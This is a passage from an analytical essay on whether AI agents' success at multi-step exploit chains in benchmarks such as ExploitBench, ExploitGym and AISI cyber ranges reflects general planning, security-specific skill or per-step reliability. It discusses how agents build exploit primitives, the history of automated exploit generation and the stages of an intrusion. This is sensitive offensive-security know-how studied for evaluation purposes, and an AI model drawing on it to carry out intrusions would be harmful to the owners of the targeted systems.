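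The wide spread of successes across classes favours a general ability, because it is more likely if the agent can work out a route from the code in front of it than if it is following recipes it has learned. An agent that relies on recipes should succeed mainly in the classes where good ones exist. The weaker models fit this pattern, with their successes concentrated in the class with the short, documented route. An agent that can work out its own route should succeed in many classes, including those with few recipes to learn.

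These numbers are weak evidence that the ability extends across kinds of flaw, though. Half of the 18 successes come from the historical set, which is a group of older flaws rather than a single kind, so they show little about this. The other nine are six of one kind and three of another. Without the total number of flaws of each kind, these counts don't show that the two kinds were equally easy for Mythos Preview.

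The larger limitation is that all 41 flaws are in V8. An agent with deep but narrow knowledge of browser engines would also succeed across different classes of V8 flaw. The finding counts against the idea that Mythos Preview had learned a handful of recipes, but it is compatible with a broad skill at browser security alone or at security in general.

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. With mitigations off, Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the flaws in ordinary applications and libraries, 21% of those in V8 and 6% of those in Linux. GPT-5.5's rates were closer together, at 14%, 15% and 11%. Both models can evidently exploit flaws in very different programs. But Mythos Preview's success still depended heavily on the kind of target, unless far fewer of the Linux flaws are exploitable at all.

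### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

The main objection to the general-ability reading is that a model can get a lot of relevant practice without anyone setting out to teach it exploits. AI companies train models on code partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Code suits this method because a program can check the answer automatically. A model trained to track down memory errors and get failing tests to pass has practised reading unfamiliar code, forming a guess about it, running an experiment and trying again, which is also most of what an exploit developer does.

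The two kinds of training may be becoming less distinct. Lee and Brumley note that developers increasingly use capability benchmarks as a source of rewards in training, and they designed ExploitBench so that the same set-up could be used for both evaluation and training. This shows how easily exploit work could fit into ordinary training on code, though it is not evidence that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview this way.

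Outsiders can't check how many of a model's training tasks resembled exploit development. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the training data and methods among the things the company did not disclose. The system card describes the training only in general terms, as material from the internet, public and private datasets and data generated by other models, followed by further training to shape the model's behaviour.

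Opus 5 provides the closest thing so far to a test of the claim. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Claude Opus 4.8. This is a stronger statement than the one about Mythos Preview, since a company can avoid explicitly training for a skill without trying to keep that skill out of training. Anthropic compared both models with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

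| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full exploits, with and without reminders | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success on nine scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

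The rise from 2 full exploits to 99 is the best evidence for Anthropic's account, because deliberate security training cannot explain it if the company kept such training out of both models. Anthropic did not optimise the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 for cyber work either, and that model produced no full exploits on ExploitBench. Across these three models, exploit performance rises with general capability.

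One reason for caution is that Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, so it may include more about these old flaws than Opus 4.8's did. Another is that Anthropic decides what counts as a cyber task, and an exercise in fixing a memory error could be classified either way.

The smallest proportional gain in the table is on CyScenarioBench, the test that most directly measures how well an agent orders dependent stages. If better planning had caused the improvement, one might expect the biggest gain there. A better understanding of how programs behave would fit the table more naturally. That understanding could be general, in that it came from ordinary training on code, yet have little to do with planning.

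The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is also hard to explain by general ability alone. Anthropic rates Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many of its other evaluations and ahead on some, but Mythos 5 produced far more Firefox exploits. The gap has persisted with Mythos 5.1, which substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests Anthropic reported. Mythos 5 may have had more security training, or it may know more. However, an early version of Opus 5 finished AISI's range The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5. Performance on network chains may track general ability more closely than performance on exploits within a single program, though the CyScenarioBench scores are evidence against this.

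ITPro reported that Anthropic also experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. That model exploited only 7 flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. If the training caused the drop, at least part of exploit skill can be separated from a model's other abilities. But Opus 4.7 was one of the models that often gave up early, so the training may have made it less persistent without much changing its ability.

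### Evidence from training that would settle it

A controlled experiment would be much more informative than comparing finished products, which differ in too many ways. A developer could train several copies of one model on the same general material. One copy would get every kind of task, and another would get no security tasks. A third would also get none of the code tasks that most resemble exploit work, such as hunting for memory errors, and would get other tasks instead so that the total amount of training stayed the same.

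If that last copy still finished chains about as often as the others, that would be very strong evidence for the general-ability reading. If removing the security tasks made little difference but removing the similar code tasks made a large difference, the chains would reflect specialised practice, even if Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview were true.

Such an experiment would be expensive at the scale of Mythos Preview. Testing the checkpoints that developers already save during training would be cheaper. AISI observed that later versions of the same model can change its estimates noticeably, so there are differences to measure. Evaluators could give each checkpoint a set of attack chains and a set of long tasks that involve no code. A general ability should raise both scores at around the same time. If the chain scores jumped just after the developer introduced a particular batch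 of training tasks, while the other scores stayed flat, that batch would be the more likely cause. Outside evaluators would need the training schedule as well as the checkpoints.

Researchers could also run the test in the other direction, by training a model further on exploit chains alone and then measuring it on long tasks outside computing. If completing chains depends on a general planning ability, and the training strengthens that ability, the model should also improve somewhat on the other tasks. A university group could try this on a small open model, although a negative result might not hold for a model the size of Mythos Preview.

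## The view that exploit chains reveal a domain skill

According to the domain-skill view, agents finish exploit chains because exploit work suits them unusually well. A program can check the result, failed attempts have few consequences, progress is visible along the way, and practitioners have written about the methods for decades. A company merger or a five-year field study has almost none of these features. An agent could therefore be very good at exploits but bad at organising most long projects.

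Heelan makes the first half of this argument in the January 2026 essay on industrialised exploit generation, but does not claim that the skill is limited to security.

### Cheap checks and free retries

Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and had them exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios with different defences and goals. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. Most solutions took less than an hour.

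Heelan calls exploit development "the ideal case for industrialisation", partly because the results are easy to check. An exploit gives an attacker an ability that the program should not allow, so an automated test can run the exploit and check for that ability. This takes seconds and needs no human. Someone who redesigns a town's bus routes may wait a year to find out whether the new ones are better, and people may still disagree about the answer.

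ExploitBench makes checking even easier. Lee and Brumley write that an agent can submit work for grading as often as it likes within its 300 turns. Results for simple submissions and crashes come back within a few seconds. Each result shows which of the 16 flags the agent has earned, but not why it missed the others. The agent keeps every flag it earns, even if a later submission fails to earn it again. Lee and Brumley chose this rule so that agents could build and test primitives separately before joining them together.

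The agent also receives instructions for using the grader's checks, most of which correspond to particular primitives. Choosing subgoals is a large part of planning, and these instructions give the agent something close to a list of them. The top flag is harder to earn piecemeal, because a single submission has to go all the way to running code of the agent's choosing.

ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, offers less guidance. It does not show the agent its progress, but the agent can study its own copy of the program and reset the target at any time.

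Feedback after each step greatly reduces the search needed to find an exploit chain. Suppose a chain has k steps with m options at each, and only one option per step is right. An agent can find this chain by trial and error, without planning. If it learns only whether the whole chain worked, it may have to try m^k combinations. If it learns after every step whether it chose correctly, it needs at most m × k tries. With five steps and ten options at each, the maximum falls from 100,000 tries to 50.

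Knowledge of documented methods reduces the search further. If that knowledge rules out eight of the ten options at each step, the 100,000 combinations fall to 32 and the 50 tries to 10. Heelan's agents relied on known methods to get past the defences, through gaps that human exploit developers already use, although the complete chains were new. For the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 joined seven operations in a way that Heelan had not seen before. Heelan could not find the method documented, but suspected that professionals might know it.

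This arithmetic assumes that an option that passes its check is also right for later steps. The historian's day pass got her through three steps, but she still didn't get her box. Feedback after each step makes planning unnecessary only if such wrong choices are rare or easy to undo. In these tests they are at least easy to undo, because the agent can go back and build a different primitive until its budget runs out.

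### Targets that give less feedback

If feedback explains much of the agents' success, they should do worse where there is less of it. The Linux kernel is one such target. Wang and colleagues note that debugging it requires special set-ups and that a crash gives the agent very little information. Mythos Preview did much worse on the Linux flaws than on the others, and GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse. The other five models produced two Linux exploits in total.

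This fits the prediction, but the kernel is also harder to exploit for other reasons. Other processes disturb the memory that an exploit depends on, and many kernel flaws involve timing that the attacker cannot fully control.

ExploitBench provides a second comparison. The compiler flaws on which all the public models failed rarely cause a crash, because they make the compiler produce wrong code instead of breaking memory rules straight away. The usual automatic checks therefore miss them, and an agent gets little sign that it is making progress. This lack of feedback could partly explain the failures, along with the difficulty of reasoning about compilers.

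Mythos Preview's few successes with compiler flaws suggest that a stronger model can sometimes succeed even when the early signals are poor. It may have created its own signals, since ExploitBench lets agents rebuild the engine with extra monitoring. Being able to design a good test would be useful in almost any long project, and this ability is harder to dismiss as a product of convenient test conditions.

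### Exploits by logic and brute force

Computers could write exploits long before language models were good at coding. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) described a system that found flaws in ordinary programs and exploited them automatically. David Brumley, one of the researchers, later worked on ExploitBench.

They turned the search for an exploit into a problem in logic. An exploit is an input ε for which

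Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

The first condition holds if the input makes the program do something unsafe, and the second holds if that behaviour gives the attacker control over what the program does next. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an exploit has to satisfy both.

The system found such an input using symbolic execution, which runs a program with an unknown in place of a real input. Suppose a program opens a door only for an even number between 41 and 43. Symbolic execution calls the number x rather than trying every number in turn. It follows the program to the point where the door opens and collects the conditions x must meet, which are that it is at least 41, at most 43, and even. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then returns 42. AEG did the same with the conditions for an exploit and ran the result to check that it worked.

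Every branch in a program can double the number of paths to check, so Avgerinos and colleagues gave the system rules for where to look first. One rule sent it further along any path where it had already found a mistake, even a harmless one. The theory, which a human hacker might call intuition, was that a confused programmer tends to make more than one mistake.

AEG produced 16 exploits in 14 open-source programs, two of them for flaws nobody had reported. It took under two minutes on average. The user had to supply part of the input for six of the exploits.

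A successor called Mayhem worked on compiled programs, without the source code. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) reported exploits for 29 programs, each taking between two seconds and almost four hours. In ten cases Mayhem started from an input that already crashed the program, a head start similar to the one ExploitGym gives its agents.

Mayhem also worked at scale. Brumley (2018) recounts in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that the Carnegie Mellon researchers ran it on 37,391 programs, using three years of processor time. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits at $21 each. For simple flaws, then, exploit production was already somewhat industrial in Heelan's sense, though it was limited by computing time instead of tokens.

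The largest public trial of these methods was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. On 4 August 2016, seven systems competed without human help over 96 rounds for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each system had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them in its rivals' copies, and repair its own copies without breaking or slowing them. A system called Mayhem won the contest, which DARPA (2016) called the first all-machine hacking tournament.

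In that contest, Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to see what breaks, and the other 33% by symbolic execution. Often symbolic execution reached a promising part of the program and fuzzing then found the flaw there. Mayhem also gave more computing power to programs where it kept finding bugs, and weighed the protection from each repair against the loss of speed. Mayhem's builders had decided in advance which kinds of choices it would make and how, though a summary that omits those details can sound like a hacker managing a long day's work.

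A machine that could not plan anything outside its field found flaws, exploited them and divided its effort between targets for more than nine hours. This history supports the domain-skill view, and proponents of the general-ability view have to explain it away.

### How far the history goes

The older systems relied on assumptions that made the task easier. AEG needed source code, handled only two types of flaw and ignored common defences. Mayhem did not try to bypass those defences either. The 2016 contest used an operating system much simpler than real ones. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) points out that it had only seven system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system.

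Small irregularities could make the methods fail. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, an overview by the Carnegie Mellon group, describes a test of Mayhem on 52 bugs in standard Linux programs. The researchers judged five of the bugs exploitable, and Mayhem exploited four of them, each in under half a minute. It failed on the fifth because the solver could not handle one condition in the formula. The condition was unnecessary, and once the researchers removed it, Mayhem finished in under five seconds. The overview concludes that automatic exploit generation is "far from being solved" and that large programs such as web browsers are beyond its capabilities.

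After winning the machine contest, Mayhem entered the annual human contest at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last of 15 teams, though it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days. It once exploited a line of code that a leading human team had failed to exploit, because it could keep track of a very complicated program state. But Brumley notes that it looked only for the kinds of flaw it had been programmed to find, whereas people can invent new kinds of attack. Members of Shellphish, another finalist team in the machine contest, wrote in Phrack (2017) that existing tools "codify only a subset of the skills of a hacker".

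A more basic objection is that these systems hardly built chains at all. *PhD Thesis*, a post by Heelan about doctoral research on exploit generation, identifies the same conceptual flaw in every earlier system Heelan knew of, including all those in the 2016 contest. Each system found an input that crashed a program, then tried to turn that input into an exploit in one step. Human exploit developers usually treat the crash as a starting point and discard most of the original input. Heelan found no earlier research that used the idea of a primitive, and no exploit-generation system that attacked browsers or operating-system kernels.

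This weakens the historical argument considerably. The record up to 2016 shows that a machine without general intelligence can produce one-step exploits, but not that it can produce a sequence of primitives, each built on the last, as agents do in ExploitBench.

Heelan's later system, presented in 2019, restores part of the argument. It divided exploit generation into stages and searched for a solution to each by trying many variations and scoring them. Heelan tested it on ten flaws in the software that runs PHP and Python programs. As a single problem, exploit generation had too many possibilities to search and no useful measure of progress. Dividing it made each stage small enough to search and provided a score to guide the search.

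The system could even look ahead in a limited way. When an early stage was slow to solve, it could assume a solution, check whether the later stages would then work, and solve the early stage only if they did. But it could do this only because Heelan had worked out the stages beforehand, for one type of flaw in one type of software.

Multi-stage exploits don't require a general planner if someone has already divided the problem into stages, but current agents often do much of that division themselves. Wang and colleagues contrast ExploitGym with older automated methods, which depended on a particular type of flaw, a fixed form of exploit or a convenient environment. Mythos Preview produced exploits in applications, a browser engine and the Linux kernel without being rebuilt for each one. ExploitBench's list of primitives helps an agent divide up the work, but ExploitGym supplies no such list,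 and Heelan's QuickJS agents had to turn an unknown flaw into usable primitives by reading code, debugging, and trial and error.

The reply succeeds against a narrow version of the domain-skill view, in which agents are just better versions of Mayhem, but it is much weaker against a broader version. An agent might be able to divide up almost any exploit problem because it has learned a great deal about software and exploits, and still be unable to divide up a problem in a field it knows less well. We can't distinguish this from general planning by looking only at varied problems within computer security.

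Some evidence suggests that ability is uneven even within security. Epoch AI reviewed the public results on Mythos Preview and found a clear jump in exploit development, but could not establish a comparable jump in finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model, and their lead maintainer saw no sign that it outperformed earlier tools. The contrast might suggest that Mythos Preview improved most where results are easiest to check. But earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Epoch AI knew of no test of that skill that still had room for improvement, so the difference may partly reflect how the skills were measured.

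Other kinds of work share the features that make exploits suitable for agents. A program can check a formal mathematical proof or run the tests on a piece of software, and a failed draft of either does little harm. If easy feedback is the main explanation, we should expect agents to do well at long tasks of those kinds too. "Domain skill" would then be a slightly misleading name, because the domain would be work that a machine can check, including security. Judging how well agents do outside such work requires evidence from other fields.

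### Offline search and one-chance action

Heelan also distinguishes between two kinds of hacking problems. Some allow offline search, in which an agent looks for a solution on its own copy of the target and uses it only when it works. Others require the agent to search in the real environment, where one wrong action can end the attempt for good.

Exploit development belongs mostly to the first group. Heelan puts much of a real intrusion in the second group: getting in through an exploit, moving between machines, keeping access and taking data. An attacker cannot work all of this out ahead of time, and a mistake may alert the defenders, who can shut the attacker out and perhaps expose the whole operation. Heelan says the QuickJS experiments provide less information about these tasks, because more tokens do not give an agent more attempts when one serious error can end the operation.

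Success when an agent has only one chance would be better evidence of planning. An agent that can retry finds out which choices cause trouble by making them, while an agent with one chance has to foresee the trouble, already know the route or be lucky. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents under such a rule, and the agents did poorly when they worked step by step, though the models were old.

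The distinction also helps interpret AISI's network results. On the Zero Energy range, the two Astra models had to act inside the network they were attacking, so they were not searching offline. But no security team was watching, and a wrong move usually wasted only time and tokens. The range therefore tested whether the models could find their way through an unfamiliar network, but not whether they could do so when a mistake would end the attempt.

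Holders of the domain-skill view would be wrong to treat work that allows only one attempt as beyond agents in principle. Heelan thinks it would be odd if models could automate programming and the running of computer systems but never these parts of hacking. Heelan suggests watching a legitimate job with the same difficulty, site reliability engineering, which is the work of keeping a company's live systems running. An agent doing that job can't try things at random, because it can't delete the main database, learn from the mistake and try again. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the work.

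Heelan proposes this as an early warning for hacking, because if companies start selling agents that do the job with general-purpose models, the same models can probably automate more of an intrusion. Such agents would also be evidence against the domain-skill view, since they would be succeeding at long tasks outside security without being able to retry without consequences, as exploit tests allow.

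## The view that long chains mainly measure step reliability

On the step-reliability view, an agent may finish a long exploit chain simply because it rarely makes mistakes, whereas the general-ability and domain-skill views both credit it with some skill at organising the work. A long chain offers many chances to go wrong, so two agents that plan equally well can get very different results if one makes mistakes slightly less often. If error rates explain the results, there is no need to assume that agents have a separate planning ability.

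### How small errors compound

Suppose a chain has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that one mistake ends the attempt, and that the chance of success at each step doesn't depend on the steps before it. The chance of finishing is then p multiplied by itself n times:

P(finish) = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 90% of ten-step chains but only 37% of hundred-step chains.

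The formula also gives the length of chain an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of chain it can complete at a given success rate, however low the error rate already is. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.5% has this effect, but it would barely change the agent's score on a test of single steps.

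This arithmetic first became popular as a reason for pessimism. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues use it to argue the opposite. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, their error rate per step has to halve in that time, say from 1% to 0.5% and then 0.25%. Each gain looks smaller than the last on a test of single steps, but task length keeps growing at the same exponential rate. A sudden rise in completed exploit chains would therefore not require any new ability.

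### A half-life measured in human time

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, as METR does. In Ord's model, an agent runs the same risk of failure for every minute of human work the task contains.

The model follows from p^n. If each step takes a person τ minutes, a task of t minutes has t/τ steps, and the chance of success is p^(t/τ). Let T₅₀ be the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Then p^(T₅₀/τ) = 1/2, and substituting this into the formula gives

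P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The formula no longer contains the length of a step, so it gives the same chance of success for one 60-minute task as for six ten-minute tasks in a row. T₅₀ works like the half-life of a radioactive element, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For the 80% horizon, setting 2^(−t/T₅₀) = 0.8 gives t = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 × T₅₀. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T₅₀.

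Ord compared the model with METR's results on 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. He also judged, without a formal comparison, that the model fitted about as well as METR's curve, which has two adjustable numbers per agent instead of one.

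Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. This would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't do two days' work by repeating the process. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

But a model without steps fits the data about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task somewhat like a chess opponent whose rating rises with the task's length. In the simplest version, an agent whose 50% horizon is h succeeds at a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which happens to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than Ord's model does.

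### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change as a task goes on:

P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the typical length of task the agent can manage. If k is 1, the risk is constant and this reduces to Ord's model. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

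This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of constant risk less than two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The change matters most for tasks far from the 50% horizon. For a task four times as long as that horizon, a constant risk predicts a 6% success rate, while a k of 0.6 predicts 20%.

If the risk of failure fell as a task went on, that would count against the step-reliability view, because it would suggest that agents that get through the early part of a task have understood something that protects them later. However, success rates can follow the same curve simply because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest. It succeeds on 38% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks, and nearly all of its eight-hour successes are on the less risky kind. If the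 risk were the same for all tasks, it would succeed on only 15% of eight-hour tasks (0.38 squared). The risk therefore appears to fall with length even though it is constant within every task.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's and Hamilton's cannot distinguish these cases. Even a perfectly measured curve would be compatible with a risk that rises during each task.

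Repeated runs of the same task have the same result more often than they would if runs were independent. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run of a task near its 50% horizon, all six of METR's runs would have the same result on only about 3% of such tasks (2 × (1/2)^6). The actual figure was about two thirds, split roughly equally between tasks GPT-5 always completed and tasks it always failed. Zhao cites a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian for METR's data as a whole, where repeated runs of a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

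So most of GPT-5's failures near its horizon came from tasks it could not do at all, not from random slips, and being a little more careful would not have helped much with those tasks. A defender of the step-reliability view can reply that each of these tasks contains a step at which GPT-5 has almost no chance. That may well be true, but then no single p describes the agent, and the formula loses most of its predictive power.

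Zhao also used the repeated runs to estimate whether the risk rises or falls. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising risk, under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In the newer data, this result disappeared for tasks whose length was measured by timing people. Even a real rise could occur either because mistakes compound within a task or because difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time people need. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhao suggests running agents on the same task at several lengths.

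### Experiments that supply the plan

Sinha and colleagues' running-total task requires no planning, so it is the most direct test of whether execution alone can fail over a long run. Execution alone can fail, though not quite as p^n assumes. The formula treats every step as equally reliable, but models that answered without reasoning became less accurate as the run went on.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that each model could see, varying how many of its past answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

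The researchers then measured how many steps a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 makes about one mistake in 9,800 steps, Claude one in 1,900 and Gemini one in 540. At those rates, all three models are more than 99.8% accurate per step, but GPT-5 managed about eighteen times as many steps as Gemini.

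Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a list of numbers can be added in any order, so a model could do parts of this single-turn task in parallel. They also describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

A follow-up study, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), describes a model tracking an exact state through 196 tool calls, each of which depends on earlier ones. A model with 99% accuracy per call would complete such a chain only 14% of the time. The system improved its odds by repeating small calculations and comparing the answers. Another follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), scores the parts of each step separately. Inserting blocks of text into the model's context harmed its running count far more than its handling of the current item. Keeping track of progress seems to be a different skill from doing the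 next step correctly, and attackers moving through a network need both.

The most extreme demonstration is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which uses the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of completing it.

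The researchers used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and made separate calls to it for every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with one another, the winning answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

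where p is the chance that a single answer is right and k is the required lead. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the system makes a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so it has about a one in a thousand chance of going wrong anywhere in the puzzle. It completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

This is the best evidence for the step-reliability view. A weak model completed a million dependent steps and did no planning, because every prompt contained the strategy. However, the method needs someone to divide the task into small steps that the model usually gets right. *LEAD* (2026) likewise found that models need this kind of division to stay stable over long runs. The errors in the million-step run were not completely random, even though the puzzle was so uniform. A few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

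### The Last Ones as a worked example

AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, so we can use the formula to estimate the success rate per step from the share of attempts that finished. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a per-step rate of 0.3^(1/32), or about 0.963. The newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, which gives about 0.984. If the formula is right, completed attacks doubled because errors fell from 3.7% of steps to 1.6%.

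The average number of completed steps offers a check. Under the formula, an agent completes at least k steps with probability p^k, so the expected number of steps is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

For p = 0.963, this gives an average of about 18 steps, but AISI reported an average of 22. The difference comes from the seven failed attempts, which averaged about 18 steps instead of the predicted 12 or so, possibly because the early steps are easier than the later ones.

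Ten attempts are too few to establish that. Even if the formula were exactly right, the average of ten attempts would have a standard error of almost four steps, so a result of 22 would not be surprising.

The estimates of p are uncertain too. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is about 7% to 65%, which puts p between 0.92 and 0.99. With 6 in 10, the interval is 26% to 88%, which puts p between 0.96 and just under 1. These intervals overlap, so the newer checkpoint may be no better at the range than the older one. The attempts show that the model can finish the attack without help. They also make it unlikely that p is as low as 0.9, since an agent with that p would finish only about 3% of the time.

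The value of p also depends on how AISI divided the attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI groups the 32 steps into 9 milestones. If p is calculated per milestone instead of per step, the same three completions in ten attempts give a success rate of 0.87.

Ord's half-life model doesn't depend on this choice, but it doesn't fit another AISI result well. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attack takes an expert 20 hours, GPT-5.5's half-life is about 11.5 hours, and Ord's model would predict success on about 62% of eight-hour tasks and fewer of the longer ones. But AISI found that GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of its six self-contained tasks of eight hours or more, with a much smaller token budget. An agent with a half-life of 11.5 hours would have at most about a 26% chance of succeeding on at least five of the six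 with one attempt at each, and a lower chance of succeeding every time over several attempts.

The half-life estimate is very rough, so this is only suggestive. Still, an hour of work on the range seems harder for GPT-5.5 than an hour of work on a self-contained task. We would expect this if a chain requires planning that a shorter task does not. It could also mean that AISI underestimated how long the range takes a human.

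### Failures that cluster

Checking p^n properly requires success rates for both the separate steps and the whole chain. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 19 models, using tasks that involve sending requests to simulated online services. A typical task starts with a failed request, which the agent has to repair and then report a result. The researchers joined these tasks into chains of up to 20 subtasks.

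The models passed 93% of the separate subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains, excluding chains from two groups that the researchers had flagged because no model passed many of them. Multiplying the success rates for the separate subtasks predicted a pass rate of only 41% for the 20-subtask chains. The prediction was almost exactly right for chains of two subtasks, but the gap widened as the chains got longer.

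Some of the gap comes from the grading. A chain's score depends on the final subtask and the earlier results that affect it, so an agent can pass without completing every subtask. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain used only 14 tool calls. An agent on a cyber range could similarly find a way to skip steps that the designers expected.

The 74% figure is an average over nine simulated services, and the failures were heavily concentrated in two of them. On those two, the models passed 4% and 18% of the 20-subtask chains. They usually failed because they reported the result wrongly after doing the work correctly. On the other seven services, they passed about 92%, almost the same as for separate subtasks. Length did very little harm unless the chain contained something the models handled badly. Wan and colleagues explain the effect of length by saying that a longer chain is more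 likely to contain such a thing.

Their results on repeated attempts are more favourable to the step-reliability view. Over five attempts at each task, the weakest model succeeded at least once on 85% of tasks and the best on 92%, but the share of tasks on which a model succeeded all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The models differed much more in how consistently they could do the tasks than in whether they could do them at all.

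Failures can also cluster within runs. Chen and colleagues describe the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. They cite Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model lost track of the business in some runs, and they rarely recovered.

### Recovery from mistakes

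The basic formula treats every mistake as fatal. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, the chance that a step does lasting damage is (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of finishing becomes

P(finish) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

An agent that gets 90% of steps right the first time and repairs 63% of its mistakes is as likely to finish as one that gets 96.3% right and repairs none. The value of 0.963 for Mythos Preview is therefore not strictly a measure of step accuracy, because it may also include repaired mistakes.

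Agents on AISI's ranges have plenty of opportunity to recover from mistakes, which usually waste only time and tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the models got further as their token budgets grew, with no sign of levelling off. It seems likely that agents often ran out of tokens while still looking for a way forward, because extra tokens would not have helped if most attempts had ended with a single fatal mistake.

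Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that agents often recover poorly from mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, made errors in 79% of its runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and that it recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents later had evidence that something was wrong, and they usually ignored it. Since the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often successful agents notice and correct mistakes.

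Good recovery may depend on planning. In the earlier experiments on myopic traps, Wang and colleagues found that an agent choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while an agent that simulated future moves recovered consistently. To recover, an agent has to notice the problem, work out which earlier choice caused it and change the rest of its route. Under the general-ability view, all of this is planning, but in the formula it appears only as a lower error rate.

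### How does the agent know which step comes next?

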